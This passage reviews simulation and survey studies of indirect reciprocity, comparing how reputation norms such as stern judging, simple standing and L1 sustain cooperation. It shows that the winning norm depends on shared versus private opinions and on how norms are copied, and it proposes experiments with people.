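Pacheco and colleagues simulated 64 tribes of 64 people. Everyone in a tribe follows the same third-order norm, and reputations are public. Members can use any of the 16 action rules, and those who earn more pass on their rule more often, so each tribe's behaviour adapts to its norm.

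In the model by Pacheco and colleagues, norms change mainly through conflicts between tribes. The losing tribe's norm shifts towards the winner's, one verdict at a time, and a few of the winner's members replace members of the losing tribe. In one version, the tribe with the higher average payoff always wins. In another, a war of attrition, a tribe with twice its opponent's average payoff wins two thirds of the time. The team ran 500 simulations of 10,000 generations for each value of b. Stern judging emerged under every type of conflict.

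When Pacheco and colleagues say that stern judging "emerged", they mean that, for each of its eight verdicts taken separately, at least 98 percent of the norms agreed on that verdict in more than half of the runs. Stern judging as a whole could still have won half of the runs or fewer. For example, if each verdict matched stern judging in 90 percent of runs, independently of the others, all eight would match in only 43 percent.

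The contest favours norms that raise a tribe's total payoff. Each act of help adds b − c to that total, so the tribes with the highest payoffs are those that keep cooperating while their members' action rules evolve. Stern judging also produced the most cooperation in the earlier calculation with 50 players and three strategies, where it kept out unconditional helpers better than simple standing did.

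But everyone in a tribe judges by the same norm in this model, so the result doesn't show that stern judging could spread among people who each choose their own norm. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that members learn their tribe's norm through education, but they don't model that learning.

### Cooperation and complexity

In *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) tested whether stern judging still does best when people can use more information. They added fourth-order norms, which also consider the recipient's previous reputation, giving 65,536 assessment rules and 256 action rules. They simulated a population of 50 under one assessment rule at a time while the action rules competed, with public reputations, b = 5, c = 1 and a 1 percent rate for each kind of error. They scored each assessment rule by its cooperation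 index, the share of donors' decisions that resulted in help.

About 0.2 percent of the rules, or roughly 130, had an index above 0.9. The cooperative rules followed a common pattern, which concerns recipients whose reputation is the same now as it was before:

- Donors become good by helping a recipient who has stayed good, and bad by refusing one.
- Good donors remain good if they refuse a recipient who has stayed bad, and become bad if they help one.

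Of the leading eight, only L2, L5, stern judging (L6) and L8 fit this pattern. These are the four that condemn a good donor for helping a bad recipient. Simple standing supported cooperation when players had only the 16 third-order action rules, but not when they had all 256.

A likely reason is that the larger set offers more ways to stop discriminating. Under simple standing, a player who helps all good recipients keeps a good reputation however she treats bad ones. Third-order action rules allow 4 ways of treating bad recipients and fourth-order rules allow 16, but only one way in each set is to always refuse help. Under fourth-order rules, drift can therefore replace discriminators with more kinds of players who help some or all bad recipients.

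Private assessment reverses this result. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found that when assessment is private and errors are rare, the four more lenient norms (L1, L3, L4 and L7) are the most cooperative, because condemning people who help bad people spreads disagreement.

Santos and colleagues also measured how complicated each norm is by counting the conditions in the shortest logical formula for when a donor is considered good.

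| Norm | A donor is good if | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | she helped | 1 |
| Simple standing | she helped, or the recipient is bad | 2 |
| L1 | she helped, or she is good and the recipient is bad | 3 |
| Stern judging | she helped and the recipient is good, or she refused and the recipient is bad | 4 |

Stern judging reached an index above 0.9 with four conditions, and more complex norms did no better. L1 is simpler but produced less cooperation in this test. In another version, players lost a tenth of c for each condition in their action rule. Fourth-order norms then failed to sustain cooperation, but stern judging still did. Its followers can use the discriminator's action rule, which has only one condition.

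Community size can matter too. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016), in *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, found that the leading norms differ between small and large communities. In the later study, however, stern judging best combined high cooperation with low complexity at every population size the researchers tried.

### Groups that share their opinions

Kessinger and colleagues let norms compete more directly by dividing a large population into two "gossip groups", each with its own norm. Members of a group share one opinion of each person, including outsiders. Everyone plays with everyone, and all players are discriminators. A player occasionally compares her payoff with someone else's and may join that person's group, adopting its norm and opinions.

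The next table shows results for a stern-judging group and a simple-standing group of equal size, with implementation and assessment errors at 2 percent each.

| Group | Thinks well of its own members | Thinks well of the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 96% | 75% |
| Simple standing | 96% | 83% |

The two groups cooperate equally well internally, but the simple-standing group helps stern judges more often than stern judges help its members. Stern judges therefore earn more, and players move to their group. With b = 5 and c = 1, the same equations show that stern judging takes over if its group starts with more than about 36 percent of players and disappears if it starts with less.

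When both groups follow the same norm, the larger one usually wins, because its members share opinions with more of the people they meet. So when stern judging wins from a starting share of 40 percent, it overcomes a disadvantage in numbers, but a handful of stern judges would still fail. Stern judging was stronger than each of the other three second-order norms, except that shunning could beat it when b was only 2. In that case, the growth of shunning took the population through a stage in which defectors could invade.

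Kessinger and colleagues also solved a version in which each person judges privately and can switch norms. In that version, simple standing outcompeted the other second-order norms over a range of benefits, and stern judging did badly. Both versions use the same game and norms, so comparing them gives the clearest evidence that whether simple standing or stern judging wins depends on whether people share opinions.

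The number of gossip groups also matters. With b = 2, splitting a population of stern judges into two groups lowered cooperation from about 93 percent to 71 percent, and with enough groups, defectors could invade. Simple standing was much less sensitive to these divisions. Stern judging may therefore suit a society with one or two widely shared sources of reputation, but not one in which each circle of friends judges reputations separately.

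*Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* adds a shared resource to the model with two gossip groups. Cooperation restores the resource and defection depletes it. When the resource is scarce, refusing to help brings a lower payoff than helping. Stern judging remains the strongest norm, and simple standing comes second. When b is 2 and the resource responds to behaviour, stern judging displaces shunning and image scoring from any starting share, but it displaces simple standing only if its starting share is above a threshold. The order changes mainly among the weaker norms, with image scoring beating shunning if the resource is always scarce.

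This result extends the gossip-group finding to new conditions but doesn't confirm it independently. It also relies on shared opinions within each group and on a population of only discriminators.

### Two norms by hand

Satoshi Uchida and Karl Sigmund had already analyzed the contest between simple standing and stern judging mathematically in 2010. A simplified version shows how much algebra can explain.

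If nobody makes mistakes and everyone sees every act, followers of the same norm always agree about who is good and who is bad. If the rest of the population also always defects, followers of the two norms agree with each other too, because nobody ever helps a person whom both groups consider bad. Both groups then earn the same, so selection has no effect on which norm is more common.

The two camps can disagree about who deserves help when the population also includes a few players who help everyone. When one of these players, Dora, helps a defector, followers of simple standing approve but stern judges do not. The next stern judge who meets Dora refuses to help her and so loses his own good name among followers of simple standing. The next follower of simple standing helps her and loses his good name among stern judges. Each camp ends up withholding help from some members of the other.

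Let s be the share of stern judges. If defectors and unconditional helpers are both very rare, stern judges earn more than followers of simple standing when

b(s² + 2s − 1) + c(1 − s) > 0

With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires s to be above about 37 percent. The tipping point in the gossip-group model was almost the same, although the disagreements there came from errors. In both cases, a large enough camp loses less when the other camp misunderstands it, and stern judges also avoid losing c when they refuse people whom the other camp would help.

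The formula explains why stern judging wins, but such calculations become unmanageable as norms are added. With two norms, each person has one of four combinations of reputations, so there are three unknown population shares. With 16 norms, there could be 65,535 unknowns. Uchida and colleagues showed that most combinations can never occur. This left 511 unknowns, few enough for a computer to solve for.

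### Copying whole norms or single verdicts

Uchida and colleagues used this method to compare two ways norms can spread. In replicator dynamics, players copy another player's whole norm. In a genetic algorithm like the one in the knockout studies, players take each letter of the norm from one of two parents. Both versions included all 16 second-order norms and used b = 7, c = 1 and no errors.

Populations that became cooperative began in much the same way under replicator dynamics and the genetic algorithm. Defection and shunning spread first, then stern judging replaced them and cooperation rose. Stern judging remained the most common norm under replicator dynamics, but it later died out under the genetic algorithm, where ALLG became the most common, followed by GGGB, simple standing and image scoring.

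The researchers then swapped the copying rules. Players now learned each letter separately in replicator dynamics, and each player copied a single parent in the genetic algorithm.

| Model | Players copy the whole norm | Players copy each letter separately |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator dynamics | stern judging most common | stern judging dies out |
| Genetic algorithm | stern judging most common | stern judging dies out |

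This shows that the copying of separate letters, and no other difference between the two models, eliminates stern judging.

Crossover can explain why. Suppose a new norm has two parents, a stern judge (GBBG) and a follower of one of the four tolerant norms, which are equally common. The chance that the new norm is stern judging is ½ × ¾ × ¾, or about 28 percent. Each player is a parent twice per generation on average, so a lone stern judge passes on her whole norm only about 0.56 times. Two tolerant parents always produce a tolerant norm. Once nearly everyone is good, stern judges don't earn enough extra to make up for this loss.

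The minor role of stern judging in the knockout studies may therefore depend partly on how players copied norms. But players in those studies also made private errors, which cause stern judges to disagree with one another. In the model of Uchida and colleagues, followers of the same norm never disagree, as if each norm had its own gossip group. Copying whole norms would probably not help stern judging if its followers made private errors for long enough.

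It is unclear which kind of copying is more realistic. A person might adopt a friend's view that helping a bad person is fine without adopting the rest of the friend's norm. But people who learn a norm as a single principle, such as "help the good and refuse the bad", would be more likely to copy all of it.

### Which alternatives players can try

Players can also learn without copying anyone. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, published in September 2026, each player keeps track of how well her own actions have paid. In one simulation the norm is image scoring, and players start out refusing everyone. They learn to help good recipients, and this behaviour is stable if

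γq > c/b

where γ is the weight they give to future payoffs and q is the chance of seeing a recipient's reputation. With b = 5, c = 1 and q = 0.5, γ must be above 0.4.

Image scoring succeeds in this simulation even though it is not an ESS, because players always refuse bad recipients and learn only how to treat good ones. They can't try helping a bad recipient, which is the deviation that makes discriminators unstable under image scoring. The simulation shows that players who care about the future can learn to help those who have helped others, but it doesn't test whether they would keep refusing everyone else.

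The study also found that players who start out defecting can learn the cooperative behaviour of each of the leading eight. It attributes escapes from defection to chance, since players learn from limited batches of experience and an unusual batch can make helping look profitable. In another game with two stable outcomes, smaller batches led to faster escapes. Cooperation could therefore begin without a pioneer norm, but the study can't show which norm would win because each population has a fixed norm.

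García and Traulsen argue that such restrictions on players' options can determine a model's outcome. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity, describing the situation precisely enough to show which strategies make sense, and starting from known facts about behaviour.

In a contest between one cooperative norm, ALLC and ALLD, two of the three strategies cooperate, so without selection the population would spend about two thirds of its time with one of those two. A moderately high level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence for the norm. The failures of simple standing and stern judging in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues are more informative, because the populations mostly defected even though two of the three strategies were cooperative.

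The same recommendation weakens the case for stern judging, because cooperation collapsed in García and Traulsen's comparison once players could also choose how to judge. Santos and colleagues fixed the norm, so their results show how well stern judging works once everyone has accepted it.

### The assumptions side by side

| Study | Who shares opinions | How norms compete | Most successful norm |
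|---|---|---|---|
| Pacheco and colleagues | everyone in a tribe | richer tribes spread their norm | stern judging |
| Santos and colleagues, 2018 | everyone | each norm gets a score for cooperation | stern judging |
| Kessinger and colleagues, gossip groups | everyone in a group | people join the group that earns more | stern judging |
| Kessinger and colleagues, private version | nobody | people switch to the norm that earns more | simple standing |
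| *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* | everyone in a group | as in the gossip groups, with a changing resource | stern judging |
| Uchida and colleagues, whole norms | followers of the same norm | all 16 second-order norms | stern judging |
| Uchida and colleagues, separate letters | followers of the same norm | all 16 second-order norms | ALLG, with other tolerant norms |
| Yamamoto and colleagues, knockouts | nobody, but errors are rare | 16 norms, copied letter by letter | simple standing, as the keystone |
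| Hilbe and colleagues | nobody | one norm against ALLC and ALLD | L2 |
| Murase and Hilbe, many groups | nobody | 2,080 norms, copied whole | L1 |

Whether people share opinions explains most of the pattern in the table. Stern judging wins only where at least some people share their opinions, and never where everyone judges privately and makes mistakes. It loses despite shared opinions only in the contest with letter-by-letter copying.

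Under private assessment, the winning norm varies between simulations. Simple standing does well once cooperation is common, while L1 and L2 are better at replacing defectors, which helps them in models where cooperation repeatedly collapses. L2 won when it faced only the two free riders, and L1 won when thousands of norms competed in many groups.

Some findings hold across nearly all these models. Under every winning norm, a good donor can refuse a bad recipient and keep her good reputation, and under all but ALLG, a donor who refuses a good recipient gets a bad reputation. Universal defection is stable in ordinary donation games, whether reputations are public or private. It stops being stable in the environmental model when resources are so scarce that refusing to help leaves a donor worse off than helping.

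Other findings depend on the model. Shunning was indispensable in the knockout studies, but in Murase and Hilbe's simulations L1, L2 and L7 can replace defectors without shunning. Image scoring loses to stern judging and simple standing from any starting share when two gossip groups compete, but it survives as a minority under both ways of copying in the mixtures of Uchida and colleagues. The level of cooperation is even less consistent. Under L1, it can be nearly complete or below 20 percent, depending on how many other norms are available and whether the population has groups.

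### What experiments with people can check

Experiments can test the verdicts on which the three norms differ. The Japanese survey by Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki supports L1 over both alternatives, because helping a bad person raised a donor's reputation and a bad donor who refused to help a bad recipient stayed bad.

Santos and colleagues see signs of stern judging in experiments with infants and toddlers, who preferred characters that helped others but also those that harmed hinderers. The second preference is weak evidence for stern judging in particular, because simple standing and L1 also let good people refuse to help bad ones, and because harming someone goes further than refusing to help. A better test is whether children dislike a character who helps a hinderer. Murase and Hilbe read one infant study as suggesting that they do, but adults in another experiment usually approved of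 helping a bad person.

Averages can also hide disagreement between people. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani found that people rated justified refusals, on average, as neither good nor bad. Most people may withhold judgement, or half may follow image scoring and condemn the refusal while the other half follow simple standing and approve of it. The second possibility deserves attention because García and Traulsen cite an experiment that found substantial variation in the norms people use.

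The survey that supports L1 has a similar limitation. Each respondent read only one of 18 versions. With about 100 responses per version, the survey can estimate the share of people who approve to within about 10 percentage points, but it can't show whether any individual judges all the situations as L1 requires. Researchers could find out by asking the same person about all three situations in the first table of this section. Answers of bad, bad and good would match stern judging, while good, good and bad would match L1.

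Experiments also need to measure how far people share their opinions, since this has the most influence on which norm wins in the models. There is some evidence that people seek out shared judgements. Kessinger and colleagues cite economic experiments in which participants tended to join the dominant institution for judging behaviour, and cooperation then improved. Pacheco and colleagues cite research on online marketplaces with public ratings, where publishing a seller's detailed history did no more for cooperation than publishing only the latest rating. This suggests that simple public reputations can work, but it isn't evidence for stern judging over image scoring, since a buyer's rating may reflect only how the seller behaved.

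Researchers could test the models by having participants watch the same acts and judge them without talking to each other. If each participant misjudges 1 percent of acts, the models predict that two participants will eventually agree about a third person's reputation about 98 percent of the time when everyone follows simple standing, but only half the time, which is no better than chance, when everyone follows stern judging. Researchers could then let some groups discuss their verdicts to see how much conversation it takes to restore agreement.
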